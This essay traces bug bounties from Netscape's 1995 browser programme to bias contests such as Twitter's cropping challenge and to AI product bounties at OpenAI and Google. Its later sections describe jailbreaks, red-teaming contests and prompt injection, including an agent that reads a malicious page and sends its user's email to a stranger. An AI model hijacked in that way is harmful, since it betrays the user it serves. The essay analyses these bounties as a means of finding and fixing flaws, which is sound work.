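# Bug Bounties for AI Models: From Software Flaws to Bias and Jailbreaks

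## What a bug bounty is and why it was proposed for AI

A bug bounty is a standing or time-limited offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws in a product. Software companies have made such offers since the 1990s, mostly for security flaws, which are mistakes in code that let an attacker steal data or take over a machine. AI companies later adopted the practice and extended it to other kinds of flaws. Twitter ran a contest in 2021 for finding bias in an image-cropping algorithm, OpenAI opened a programme for security flaws in its products in 2023, and in 2024 Anthropic offered money to people who could bypass a model's safeguards on a whole range of dangerous questions. Bug bounties started with web browsers, and whether they suit AI systems depends a good deal on why they worked there.

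On 10 October 1995 Netscape, whose Navigator was the first widely used browser, announced a "Bugs Bounty" for the test version of Navigator 2.0. *Bugs Bounty?? ... shhh ... I'm huntin wa'bits* (1995), an anonymous post to the cryptography and privacy mailing list Cypherpunks, reproduced the rules with sarcastic commentary. The first person to report a severe security flaw would get a cheque for $1,000. Reporting a lesser security flaw earned an item from the company's shop, and reporting any other severe bug earned a place in a draw for fifty mugs and fifty polo shirts. Netscape had to be able to reproduce the bug, and it alone decided what was severe. Its spokeswoman said in the Associated Press' *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks* that the aim was to "harness the intelligence of all the people out there on the Internet".

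Some of those people were unimpressed. Under the subject line "Netscape rewards are an insult", one Cypherpunk called it offensive to expect free testing from real experts in return for a T-shirt, and suggested an auction instead, with bids starting at $25,000 a hole and Netscape paying double what anyone else offered. Someone who replied anonymously on 16 October 1995 disliked the auction but agreed that neither a cup nor $1,000 would win over the best people. A later message in the thread quotes David A. Wagner calling the bounty "an improvement" because it showed some concern for security. Young (1995), a programmer, had found a repeatable crash within half an hour of trying the beta, and joked that he would probably wait for the final release before looking seriously. Much of this was banter, but people who run bounty programmes still have to work out what a finding is worth, who else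 might buy it, and whether their rules encourage people to withhold what they find.

The next notable bounty came from Netscape's successor, the Mozilla Foundation, which maintains the Firefox browser. In August 2004 it offered $500 for each critical security bug. Its staff judged the reports, and a Linux company and the entrepreneur Mark Shuttleworth provided the funding, according to Mozilla (2004). Google began paying for bugs around 2010. By 2013 about thirty vendors and projects offered bounties, according to Network Computing's *Bug Bounty Programs Beat Internal Researchers*, though Apple, Adobe and Oracle still did not. Hundreds of organisations now run bounties, most often through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which connect companies with bug hunters and can receive and check reports on a company's behalf.

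### The life of a report

Suppose a hunter discovers that a specially built web page makes a browser leak data from its memory. The hunter first reads the programme's scope, which lists the systems and kinds of flaw it accepts reports about. A flaw outside the scope may earn nothing, however severe it is. The rules usually also contain a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action or close accounts over good-faith testing, since such testing can resemble an attack. The hunter then submits a report with the steps that reproduce the leak.

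Staff at the company or the platform then triage the report, checking whether it is genuine, new and in scope, and how serious it is. Many genuine reports are not new. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, collected 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium, the open-source code behind Google Chrome, and found that 3,905 described a flaw already reported. For Firefox, the figure was 1,262 of 6,066. Programmes typically pay nothing for duplicates, even when the report is valid.

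If the report is accepted, its severity rating largely sets the payment. The developer then writes a fix. Atefi and colleagues measured a mean of 81 days from first report to patch for flaws in Chromium's stable releases, the ones ordinary users run, and 74 days for Firefox's. The hunter normally keeps the flaw secret until it is fixed. Under coordinated disclosure, the hunter publishes the flaw only at a time agreed with the organisation that must fix it.

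### Neighbours of the bounty, and some vocabulary

A vulnerability disclosure programme offers the same kind of reporting channel as a bug bounty and promises a response but no payment. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the attackers may be staff, contractors or volunteers. Unlike bounty hunters, contractors are paid even if they find nothing. A prize contest has a deadline and a fixed prize fund, and usually ranks its entrants, so a valid finding may win nothing because others did better.

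*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a current contest. In October 2026 Gray Swan, which tests AI models for their developers, offered $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and released new attack scenarios each week until 2 November. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI labs, which are much closer to red teaming because vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without their usual guardrails. People use the word "bounty" loosely. Twitter used it for what was really a contest, and Netscape described its own bounty as a contest.

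The Gray Swan contest concerned prompt injection, in which a third party plants text that makes an AI agent (a model that browses the web or takes other actions for someone) act against its user. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and the attacker is the user. A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that works across a wide range of forbidden requests or, in a bounty, across a fixed list of test questions. One common safeguard is a safety classifier, a separate automated system that monitors a model's inputs, outputs or internal states and blocks dangerous exchanges.

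Programmes also differ from one another in ways that affect what they can find. Kenway, François and colleagues, in *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, a 2022 report for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that studies harm from algorithms, sorted these choices into "design levers". Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, later used the levers to compare AI programmes. The ones that matter most for AI are these:

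| Lever | Settings |
|---|---|
| Participation | Public: anyone may report. Private: only people whom the organisation invites. |
| Duration | Ongoing: reports welcome at any time. Time-limited: a set period, for a specified range of systems. |
| Access | Closed box: testers see only what the public sees. Open box: testers also get, for example, source code or internal documents. |
| Scope | Anything from a few kinds of flaw in a few systems to every flaw in every system. |
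| Disclosure | Delayed full disclosure: hunters may publish after a set time without asking. Coordinated disclosure: both sides agree the timing. Non-disclosure: hunters may not publish. |

Hunters and companies have the most reason to disagree about disclosure. Kenway and colleagues point out that platforms usually give the company a right of non-disclosure, and that their decisions tend to favor companies because companies provide the platforms' income.

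### The proposal for AI

Kucenko and colleagues trace the idea of bounties for AI bias to two 2018 articles. In *Bias Bounty Programs as a Method of Combatting Bias in AI*, Rubinovitz (2018) described how bias came to light at the time. Someone noticed that a deployed system treated people unfairly and went to the press, the company got brief bad publicity, and the people affected got an apology at best. Rubinovitz argued that paying for reports would compensate them and might bring quicker fixes. Each company would define bias "in accordance with" its own values. Rubinovitz acknowledged that companies would need staff to sort through spam and might not want to hire them. Companies could adopt the scheme voluntarily, or governments could mandate it, most easily for software they use themselves.

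In the other article, *We Need Bug Bounties for Bad Algorithms*, the legal scholar Elazari Bar On was more worried about the law. Auditors who test algorithms from outside often need to scrape websites or create fake accounts, which put them at risk under American anti-hacking law. Security researchers had faced the same unclear law, and bounty contracts had given them a way to work within it. Elazari Bar On wanted a similar market for "bias bugs", perhaps beginning with unpaid or invitation-only programmes, and expected that it would be years before a biased algorithm cost a company as much as a data breach.

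In 2020 Miles Brundage and 58 co-authors, including Rubinovitz, extended the idea in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how AI developers could support claims about their systems with evidence. The report recommended that developers pilot bias bounties, which pay people for showing that an AI system treats groups of people unfairly, and safety bounties, which pay for showing that a system can cause or assist harm, even if it has no conventional security flaw.

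Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) briefly restated the case for AI bug bounties in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*. They wrote that academics and journalists had uncovered much of what was known about harms from AI, despite limited access and often hostility from the developers. Security research had been similarly antagonistic at first, but bounties gave researchers an income and gave companies time to fix flaws before the public learned of them.

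Brundage and his co-authors thought the analogy imperfect. They listed six problems in setting up such a programme: how much to pay for flaws of different severity, how to solicit and judge submissions, how to disclose findings promptly, how to build reporting tools into a deployed product, how to handle fixes, and how to avoid perverse incentives, such as drawing talented people into badly specified searches. They also warned that a bounty cannot by itself make a system safe or fair. Avin and colleagues added that bounties do not shift the burden from developers, who should spend more on finding problems before release.

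### Four premises

Underneath the analogy lies an argument, which needs all of the following to be true at least roughly:

1. Outsiders find flaws that insiders miss.
2. It is possible to define a flaw and to check whether a report shows one.
3. A developer who knows of a flaw can fix it.
4. Paying per finding is good value.

There is fairly strong evidence that outsiders add to what insiders find in browsers. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of the Chrome and Firefox bounties and found that bounty reports accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Insiders might have found the same flaws a month later, but a newer study by Atefi and colleagues suggests that the two groups look in different places. In both browsers, external and internal reports differed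 significantly in severity, type of programming error and the part of the browser affected. In Chromium, insiders most often reported code that accessed memory outside its allotted area, while outsiders most often reported code that used memory after the browser had released it. It is less clear whether outsiders look where attackers do. Every exploited Chromium flaw in the data affected stable releases, compared with 79% of external reports, but there were only 37 exploited flaws, which is a weak basis for conclusions.

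The case for outsiders might be even stronger with AI in some respects. People affected by a biased system know things about it that its developers don't, and fooling a chatbot takes no training in software. The best performer on Gray Swan's original 2024 platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. But Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack frontier models, because attacks on agents take more technical skill. Outsiders with closed-box access may also find a problem without being able to tell how widespread it is.

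Flaws are easier to define and check in ordinary software than in AI models. A browser either leaks memory or doesn't, and a second person following the same steps will usually see the same result. Netscape could therefore make reproducibility a condition of payment, even though "severe" remained a matter of opinion. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so the same prompt may produce nine refusals and then a harmful answer. Someone must decide how often a prompt must produce harmful answers to count as a flaw, and whether two differently worded prompts are separate findings or duplicates. Whether an answer is harmful is also more open to dispute than whether a browser leaks memory. Kucenko and colleagues note that an organisation has to define bias precisely enough to guide hunters without excluding biases nobody anticipated. Rubinovitz's answer is to let the company decide,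 but the company has the most to lose from a broad definition.

Even in software, the value of fixing the flaws hunters find was once controversial. Some researchers argued that attackers would never find most flaws, and that a patch mainly draws attention to them. That argument holds only if independent rediscovery is very rare, but Atefi and colleagues found that somebody rediscovered about 9% of the flaws in stable releases of each browser they studied. Rediscoveries also clustered soon after the first report, which suggests that there are a limited number of easy flaws and that hunters and developers can exhaust them together.

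AI models may not have a pool of this kind. A software patch changes faulty lines of code, but a model usually has no faulty line to change. The developer may have to retrain the model, which costs money and can alter its behaviour elsewhere, or add a safety classifier, which may block harmless requests too. Either remedy may stop the reported prompt but miss similar ones. Bias can require more drastic remedies, and Kucenko and colleagues mention rebuilding from an entirely new dataset or retiring the system. Brundage and his co-authors anticipated some of these problems and suggested paying for certain findings even when no fix is ready, since users benefit from accurate documentation of a system's limits. That is a sensible reason to pay, but it differs from the one that justified browser bounties.

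Finifter and colleagues found that Chrome's programme had cost about $580,000 for 501 bounties and Firefox's about $570,000 for 190, or roughly $1,160 and $3,000 each. They estimated that rewards cost an average of $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, compared with about $500 for one developer on a browser security team. The most productive employee on the internal team found 263 flaws at Chrome and 48 at Firefox, fewer than each programme paid for. Sridhar and Ng (2021) later reached a similarly favourable conclusion for companies of all types, using a large set of HackerOne data and statistical methods meant to separate cause from correlation. Ng worked for HackerOne, but the result fits the independent browser study.

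The daily figures include rewards but not the wages of the people who read the reports. They are also low partly because hunters who find nothing go unpaid. Network Computing notes that three of the 82 outsiders who reported Chrome bugs earned more than $80,000 over the three years, and the typical recipient in either programme collected a single reward. *Bounty Everything*, for which Ellis and Stevens interviewed hackers, describes the work as piecework without the job security of a company's core security staff.

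An AI developer weighs the same costs and benefits but can estimate them less reliably. Triage costs more if each report needs repeated trials, or an expert to judge whether an answer is dangerous. The benefit is smaller if a fix covers only the submitted prompt, because the company could then keep paying for variations of the same weakness indefinitely. Raising the reward doesn't necessarily help. Kucenko and colleagues warn that very large rewards can attract many hunters who investigate superficially, which leaves the same staff with more false reports to read.

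## Bounties for bias in algorithms

Companies have run far fewer bias bounties than security bounties. The first, which Twitter held over one week in the summer of 2021, is still the best documented.

### Twitter's cropping contest

In January 2018 Twitter began cropping photo previews with a saliency model, which predicts where people will look first in an image. The software centred each crop on the highest-scoring point. Developers train saliency models on recordings of people's eye movements, often those of college students. In September 2020, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), a white PhD student named Colin Madland tweeted that the cropping favoured his face over a Black colleague's, and other users tested pairs of faces themselves that weekend. Twitter's machine learning ethics team then ran its own tests and found that the cropping tended to favour women over men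 and white people over Black people. The BBC's *Twitter algorithm prefers slimmer, younger, light-skinned faces* gives the racial gap as 4% from demographic parity, meaning equal treatment of the two groups. In May 2021 Twitter began showing standard photos uncropped on its mobile app.

Kyra Yee, a research engineer on the team, thought this study was too narrow, partly because it reduced race to Black and white. The team's director, Rumman Chowdhury, had thought of a bias bounty three years earlier at the hacker conference DEF CON. The team now had about four weeks to organise one for the 2021 conference. Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) invited entries from anyone with a HackerOne account between 30 July and 6 August. Twitter kept the contest separate from its security bounty and shared the model and the cropping code. Entrants had to go beyond what Twitter had already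 published and submit code that let the judges reproduce the harm.

The five prizes totaled $7,000. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Lausanne, won the first prize of $3,500. He used computer-generated faces so that he could change some features, leave the rest roughly the same, and see which changes raised the saliency score. HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases* reports that the score rose with lighter skin in 37% of cases, with a more stereotypically feminine face in a quarter, and with a younger one in 18%. One person judged how feminine the faces looked, so part of the result is subjective.

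The start-up HALT AI won $1,000 for showing that in photos of several people the model almost never picked out someone with white hair. Roya Pakzad, who researches technology and human rights, won $500 for comparing memes in English and Arabic and finding that the software was more likely to crop out the Arabic. The "most innovative" entry, which also won $1,000, found a preference for emojis with lighter skin. The last $1,000 went to the "most generalizable" entry, which showed that padding around an image could bypass the cropping, though this is more a way of manipulating the software than a bias in it.

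### Scoring a harm

Kucenko and colleagues describe the rubric Twitter wrote to help judges compare entries on subjects as different as white hair and Arabic script. Each type of harm carried base points. Stereotyping, denigration and under-representation earned more than psychological, economic or reputational harm, and harms from ordinary photos earned more than those that needed a doctored image. The judges then applied multipliers for severity, number of users affected, likelihood of harm (or, for doctored images, ease of attack), justification for the method, clarity of the demonstration, and creativity.

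Entrants had to grade themselves, so a real entry shows the arithmetic. Verő's *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive* tested for class bias with Dollar Street, a collection of photos of household objects from homes in 50 countries, labelled by family income. For each of 31 subjects, such as floors and toothbrushes, Verő placed a photo from the poorest quarter of the collection beside one from the richest and recorded which the model favoured. It tended to favour poorer homes in pictures of rooms and richer homes in pictures of small objects. Verő suspected that the model was responding to clutter in the rooms and to shiny surfaces and logos on the objects.

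She claimed 20 points for stereotyping, 15 for erasure, 20 for under-representation and 8 for reputational harm, or 63 in all. Her multipliers were 1.2 for damage, 1.3 for affected users, 1.3 for likelihood, 1.0 for justification (she called the findings preliminary) and 1.5 for clarity. She added these together before multiplying:

63 × (1.2 + 1.3 + 1.3 + 1.0 + 1.5) = 63 × 6.3 = 396.9

Adding the multipliers gives each one a fairly small effect on the score. Raising her justification grade from 1.0 to 1.5 would have gained Verő about 32 points, whereas the claim of stereotyping alone was worth 126. The score therefore depends heavily on how many types of harm an entrant may claim for one finding, and entrants interpreted that rule differently. In *Language bias in an image cropping algorithm*, mattjdavis also added the multipliers but treated two types of harm as alternatives, worth 93 or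 124 points. Adding the two together, as Verő did with hers, would have given 217.

The team had little time to settle such questions. According to Tech Brew, it had only eight entries by the last evening and about four times as many the next morning, with less than 48 hours to grade them. The judges disagreed, and some of the staff were attached to entries that had scored badly. The team invented a category of honourable mentions on the spot for important findings with low scores, which suggests that it did not fully trust the rubric either.

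### What the critics said

Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League praised much of the scoring but objected to the extra credit for the number of people affected. The worst harms often fall on small groups, and a researcher seeking points would have less reason to study, say, trans people. The penalty was mild by Verő's arithmetic, since a multiplier of 1.0 for affected users instead of 1.3 would have lowered her score by 19 points, or 5%. That could still decide a close contest, and it works against the bounty's purpose if the purpose is to find what the company overlooked.

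Outsiders cannot check how the judges handled this because Twitter did not publish the winners' scores. According to Kucenko and colleagues, Kenway and colleagues called that a missed opportunity because other organisations could not see how the framework worked in practice. They also pointed out that the people who first raised the problem in 2020 received nothing.

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns for responsible use of algorithms, had a more basic complaint, that the cropping model was relatively unimportant. The algorithms that rank the timeline and target advertisements matter more, and those stayed closed. Twitter had also already studied the cropping model, published the results and withdrawn it from part of the service. The choice was still defensible, because the code was already open source, which helped the team calm colleagues' worries about trade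 secrets, and they probably could not have got legal approval to release the timeline algorithm in four weeks. But a contest on a model the company was already abandoning is weak evidence that companies will open up the models they depend on.

Paola Lopez, in a 2023 conference article, questioned how open even this model was. Entrants could submit images and get back heat maps, scores and crops, but they could not really see how the model produced them. Kucenko and colleagues nevertheless class the access as "open box", because Twitter provided the model and code. Both descriptions seem fair, since the access was enough to demonstrate a bias, as the winners did, but much less helpful for explaining one. Lopez also argued that Twitter gained more from the exchange than the entrants did, because it collected knowledge from many people it did not pay. Kayser-Bril put the number of unrewarded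 participants at about 25. Divided among all entrants, the prize money comes to a little over $200 each.

In Twitter's *Sharing Learnings From the First Algorithmic Bias Bounty Challenge* (2021), Yee and the user researcher Irene Font Peradejordi wrote that the results confirmed their view that "we can't solve these challenges alone". ZDNet's *Twitter algorithmic bias bounty challenge unveils age, language and skin tone issues* (2021) reports their view that the contest had quickly turned up a wide range of problems, including effects on veterans, religious groups and people who write in non-Western scripts, when most discussion of bias focused on race and gender. They thought the model had often learned these biases from its eye-tracking data, which other developers also use, and hoped those developers would take note.

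So outsiders did find problems that insiders had missed, which is the first thing a bounty needs. When the contest opened, Tech Monitor's *Could bias bounty competitions tackle AI discrimination?* quoted experts who said that such schemes also require a commitment to change. Twitter's spokesperson later told ZDNet that the goal "was not to identify additional changes we need to make to our product". The statement was credible because the company had mostly removed the model by then, but as a result the best-known bias bounty never tested whether a report leads to a repair.

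### Later contests

Kucenko and colleagues searched in November 2024 for every programme that had offered outsiders money to identify and report bias in AI. They found five, all American and time-limited.

| Organiser | Year | What participants did | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2021 | Looked for harms in a cropping model the company had used | $7,000 |
| Bias Buccaneers | 2022 | Built a model to label faces by skin tone, perceived gender and age | $16,000 |
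| US Department of Defense | 2024 | Looked for bias in a language model's answers | $24,000 |
| Bugcrowd | 2024 | Look for bias in clients' language models, by invitation | Set with each client |
| Humane Intelligence | 2024 | Mostly improved datasets or built models, in three contests | About $10,000 per contest |

The Defense Department's contest comes closest to an ordinary bug bounty. For a month and a half, members of the public in the United States could question an open-source language model through a chat window, with no coding required, and report answers that discriminated against legally protected groups in situations relevant to the department. Keith Hoodlet, a security professional, won the $9,000 first prize for finding that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that a superior officer was a man, often answering "yes, sir!" Everyone who got through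 the qualifying stage received $250, which at least partly addresses the complaint about unpaid work. The department announced a second contest, but the survey found no further information about it.

Bias Buccaneers, a nonprofit founded by people who had organised Twitter's contest, instead ran a competition to build a fair classifier. It gave entrants 15,000 synthetic faces, only some of them labelled, and scored their models partly on accuracy and partly on how far accuracy varied between groups. The competition had no place for reports from people harmed by unfair classifiers. Its description on the website of the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation lists Microsoft and Twitter among the companies involved and mentions soft commitments to at least two more bounties in 2023. Kucenko and colleagues could find neither these later bounties nor the winners of the first.

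Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit led by Chowdhury, announced a series of ten contests. Beginners in the first contest did something like bug hunting by looking for gaps in a set of test prompts and writing new prompts that drew harmful output. More advanced entrants generated synthetic data or built a model to predict which prompts would cause problems. In the second contest, entrants built software to recognise extremist propaganda in images. In the third, which also had a prize for position papers, they worked on choosing sites for tree planting in India. These exercises may be useful, and they train people in assessing AI, but they are bounties only in a loose sense because participants did not report flaws to the maker of a live product.

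Bugcrowd's service involves reporting flaws to the owners of the affected systems, and it pays more for severe flaws. The work is private, so outsiders have little way of knowing what it has found.

### Paying for a repair along with the flaw

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (2022), by Ira Globus-Harris, Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, proposes a scheme in which hunters build a model as part of their report. As Kucenko and colleagues summarise it, a hunter identifies a group of people for whom the existing model does badly and submits another model that does better for that group. The organiser tests the submission on data the hunter has not seen. If the improvement is real, the organiser merges the two models, so that the new one handles cases in the group and the old one handles the rest.

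Suppose a bank's model predicts whether applicants will repay a loan, and it is wrong for 10% of them. A hunter notices that it is wrong for 30% of self-employed applicants, who make up 5% of the total, and submits a model that is wrong for only 18% of them. Among 10,000 applicants, 500 are self-employed, and mistakes about them fall from 150 to 90. Those 60 fewer mistakes lower the total error rate by 0.6 percentage points, to 9.4%. Nobody outside the group is worse off, because their predictions haven't changed.

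The process also eventually ends. If each accepted repair must reduce total error by at least 0.1 points, a model that starts with 10% error can receive at most 100 repairs. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that the model converges either to the best one possible given the information available about each case (the "Bayes optimal" model) or to a point where the participants can find no further improvements. Costs are limited too, since an organiser that pays $1,000 for each point of total error removed would owe at most $10,000 for this model.

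Hunters might learn the test data by submitting repeatedly until something passes, so the framework includes statistical safeguards against this. In a trial with 83 students in 36 teams, approaches that combined human exploration of the data with automated search did better than purely algorithmic ones. This is modest evidence that human hunters can improve on automated search alone, although students on a set task are not much like the public.

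The scheme handles checking and fixing well, but only for a narrow kind of bias. It needs a correct answer for each case, and there is no correct way to crop a photo of two people. It also relies on existing data. If the bank's records contain hardly any self-employed applicants, or omit the facts that would predict whether they repay, no submission can supply the missing data, though a failed attempt may show where to collect more.

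Small groups are at a disadvantage here too. If the self-employed were 0.5% of applicants, the same repair would lower total error by only 0.06 points. That would fall short of the threshold in the example, and where payment depends on total error, the repair would earn a tenth as much. The test data would include only about 50 self-employed people, so a fall from 15 mistakes to 9 could easily be due to chance. Costanza-Chock's objection to Twitter's rubric therefore applies even more strongly to the mathematical version.

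### Why so few companies have followed

The research firm Forrester was badly wrong when it predicted that many major companies would offer bias bounties or something similar in 2022. Kucenko and colleagues write that, by the time of their search, Twitter was still the only company to have held one for its own AI tool. One researcher did the search, in English, so the count could be slightly low. Halladay (2022), in *Should Your Company Put a Bounty on Biased Algorithms?*, reported that some smaller companies were following Twitter's lead. Kenway and colleagues also mention a related case in which the video game company Rockstar Games used a bounty to find systematic errors in the algorithms that flag cheating players.

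The survey collects several explanations, many of them from the AI scientist Lance Eliot. Companies may fear that a bounty looks like an admission of bias, that the access it requires will help attackers, or that hunters will use a finding to press for more money. They may also fear the kind of publicity Twitter received. Tech Brew quotes an NBC News headline that read "Twitter's racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamophobic, researchers find".

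Kayser-Bril's explanation is probably the most important. Security bounties pay well because companies have clear financial and regulatory reasons to care about security, whereas the people harmed by a biased algorithm are often not paying customers, and regulators seldom enforce the rules. A company that ignores a security hole may be attacked, but one that ignores a bias suffers mainly when the public finds out, which a bounty makes more likely. British government guidance and the American standards agency NIST both recommend bias bounties, but this has not changed companies' incentives much.

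Another criticism is that companies should not be the ones running bias bounties. *Bound by the Bounty* (2023), by Nathan Dennler and colleagues, reports on a workshop about bias bounties from queer perspectives. According to a summary by Kucenko, Dennler and colleagues, participants worried that taking part could out people or expose them to hateful material, that a company judging its own failings has a conflict of interest, and that a bounty gives them no way to question whether a system should exist at all. *Bound by the Bounty* concludes that bounties "cannot be effective" unless the affected communities own them. Yee and Font Peradejordi, who had helped to run Twitter's bounty, co-wrote the paper.

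Community ownership would remove the conflict of interest and let people who know a harm at first hand decide how much it counts, but it would not give them the power to change the model. A contest at Penn State had the same problem, though a university is not a community in Dennler's sense. It paid $750 to Nargess Tahmasbi, who asked the image generator Midjourney for pictures of computer scientists winning awards and got 27 people, only one of them a woman. The finding was clear and needed no code, but the contest's organiser could not fix Midjourney. Dennler and colleagues recognise this problem and want outside incentives that would make companies act on what communities find.

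Humane Intelligence is planning challenges that might bring the two sides closer together. Its *Programs and services* lists two with the organisation Digital Green on FarmerChat, an AI assistant for smallholder farmers in sub-Saharan Africa and India. Both are to draw on the experience of women farmers. Another, with Tattle Civic Tech, concerns intimate images whose meaning depends on local culture. The FarmerChat challenges would at least concern a named product and its users, although participants would again work with datasets.

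## Which flaws AI companies pay for in their products

AI companies also run ongoing bounties on their live products, and these are much more like Netscape's bounty than Twitter's contest. The company pays for each accepted report and can fix the flaw itself. But these bounties mostly exclude bias, along with nearly all other problems with a model's output. OpenAI's programmes help explain why, since the company gave a reason for its exclusions in 2023 and relaxed some of them in 2026.

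### OpenAI's security bounty

OpenAI (2023) announced its bug bounty on 11 April 2023, with rewards from $200 for minor flaws to $20,000 for exceptional ones. Hunters looked for conventional security flaws, such as weak login checks or exposed keys to the company's API, the interface through which other software uses its models. They reported what they found through Bugcrowd. Within a day, more than 500 people had signed up and hunters had found 14 flaws (Pringle, 2023, *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'*). Most rewards were between $200 and $300, though one was $6,500.

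OpenAI's bug bounty program did not pay people just for getting ChatGPT to say something terrible. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* quotes the rules, which excluded the content of prompts and responses unless it had a "directly verifiable security impact". OpenAI explained that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often needed substantial research. It therefore asked people to report them on a separate form, which its researchers could use to improve the model.

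Brundage and his co-authors had anticipated this problem of repair. It also affected who got credit, because OpenAI promised to acknowledge hunters whose reports led to "a code or configuration change", and a jailbreak report may lead to neither. But the difficulty of repair is a better reason to handle jailbreaks through a different process than to pay nothing for them. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that many people already look for such flaws and share them on Twitter for entertainment. A reward would give them a reason to tell the developer.

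OpenAI made the same distinction in its policy on CVE numbers, which identify security flaws in a public catalogue. The company does not assign numbers to jailbreaks or hallucinations (OpenAI, 2025). It generally doesn't number flaws on its own servers either, so the exclusion is less dismissive of safety research than it may seem. Still, the main public record of software flaws won't show how many jailbreaks people have reported to OpenAI.

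OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 409 flaws by March 2026, or about twelve a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI had raised the top reward to $100,000 the year before, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. In November 2026 it more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that critical flaws in core products now earn up to $30,000 and exceptional ones still earn up to $100,000. Bonuses for high-quality reports and loyalty can bring the total to $172,000. OpenAI apparently still thinks outside researchers are worth paying, even though its engineers also use its models to find flaws.

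### The Safety Bug Bounty

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a second public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for risks that don't count as security flaws. It covers these problems:

- **Hijacked agents.** Text from an attacker takes over someone's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. The attack must work at least half the time.
- **Other harmful actions by agents.** An agent does something forbidden on OpenAI's own website at scale, or does something else that could plausibly cause material harm.
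- **Leaks of proprietary information.** For example, a model's output reveals company secrets related to its reasoning.
- **Evasion of account controls.** Someone gets around the checks against automated use, manipulates the signals that make an account look trustworthy, or escapes a ban.

Leaks of company secrets mainly endanger OpenAI, so "safety" only loosely describes part of this list. The hijacking category is more significant because it covers flaws in how a model responds to text, which the 2023 rules would have excluded unless the hunter could also show a security impact.

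The 50% rule sets how often a flaw must appear to count, but the threshold is high. If an attacker's web page hijacks one in ten of the agents that read it, and a thousand agents do, the attacker takes over about a hundred of them, yet the attack falls well short of OpenAI's threshold. Applying the rule reliably also takes many trials. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten, so a triage team that ran only ten trials would often accept attacks that fall below the threshold. With a hundred trials, the chance of accepting this attack drops to about 3%.

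Safety reports also pay much less than reports of conventional flaws. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives a maximum of $7,500, for reports that describe a severe, consistently reproducible problem and clearly recommend how to deal with it. Hunters who can find either kind of flaw therefore have a strong financial reason to look for conventional ones.

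### A rude answer, a leaked email and a biased ranking

OpenAI's public programme doesn't pay for jailbreaks that make ChatGPT insult someone, a case OpenAI mentions specifically, or for those that produce information anyone could find with a search engine. It also excludes jailbreaks that produce dangerous information. OpenAI handles those in private campaigns on particular harms, such as its biology bounties.

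OpenAI is much more interested in reports of an agent that reads a malicious web page and then sends its user's email to a stranger. The bounty hunter can put a distinctive message in a test account and check whether it reaches the outside recipient. If it does in at least half of the attempts, the report should qualify, though OpenAI's staff may still move it to the security bounty, depending on the cause.

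Suppose a recruiter asks ChatGPT to rank job applicants, and it tends to rank women below equally qualified men. None of OpenAI's listed categories clearly covers this, though the one for other harmful actions might apply if an agent rejected the women itself. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they create "direct paths to user harm" and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". But the user here is the recruiter, while the people harmed are applicants who may never have used ChatGPT. The remedy might be to retrain the model, which may not count as a discrete step. One ranking would prove little, so a hunter would have to compare many pairs of CVs that differed only in the applicant's sex, without knowing whether OpenAI would consider the result in scope. The Defense Department's contest, by contrast, explicitly invited findings of this kind.

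### Google and Microsoft

Google launched a separate bounty for AI flaws in October 2025. It had previously handled such reports in its programme for abuse of its products. Two of its employees admitted that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. TechRadar lists prompt injection among the flaws that Google now accepts, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists it as out of scope. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders report AI flaws, describes the rules more precisely. Google defines four types of prompt attack and accepts three of them, while violations of its content rules go through other channels. Eligibility seems to depend on the result, since a prompt that changes a victim's account can earn money and one that merely produces a bad answer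 can't.

Google's stated reason for excluding content problems is that a bounty is the wrong format for them. It prefers that users report them through the feedback tools in its products and include the model used, the context and other details. This reason is practical, since an answer can be hard to investigate without those details. But Google pays for some other problems that have no simple fix. *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covers an older Google programme, describes abuse risks as often inherent in a feature, which may need protection against large-scale misuse rather than removal. If a bounty can handle those risks, the lack of a simple fix isn't a sufficient reason to exclude jailbreaks or bias.

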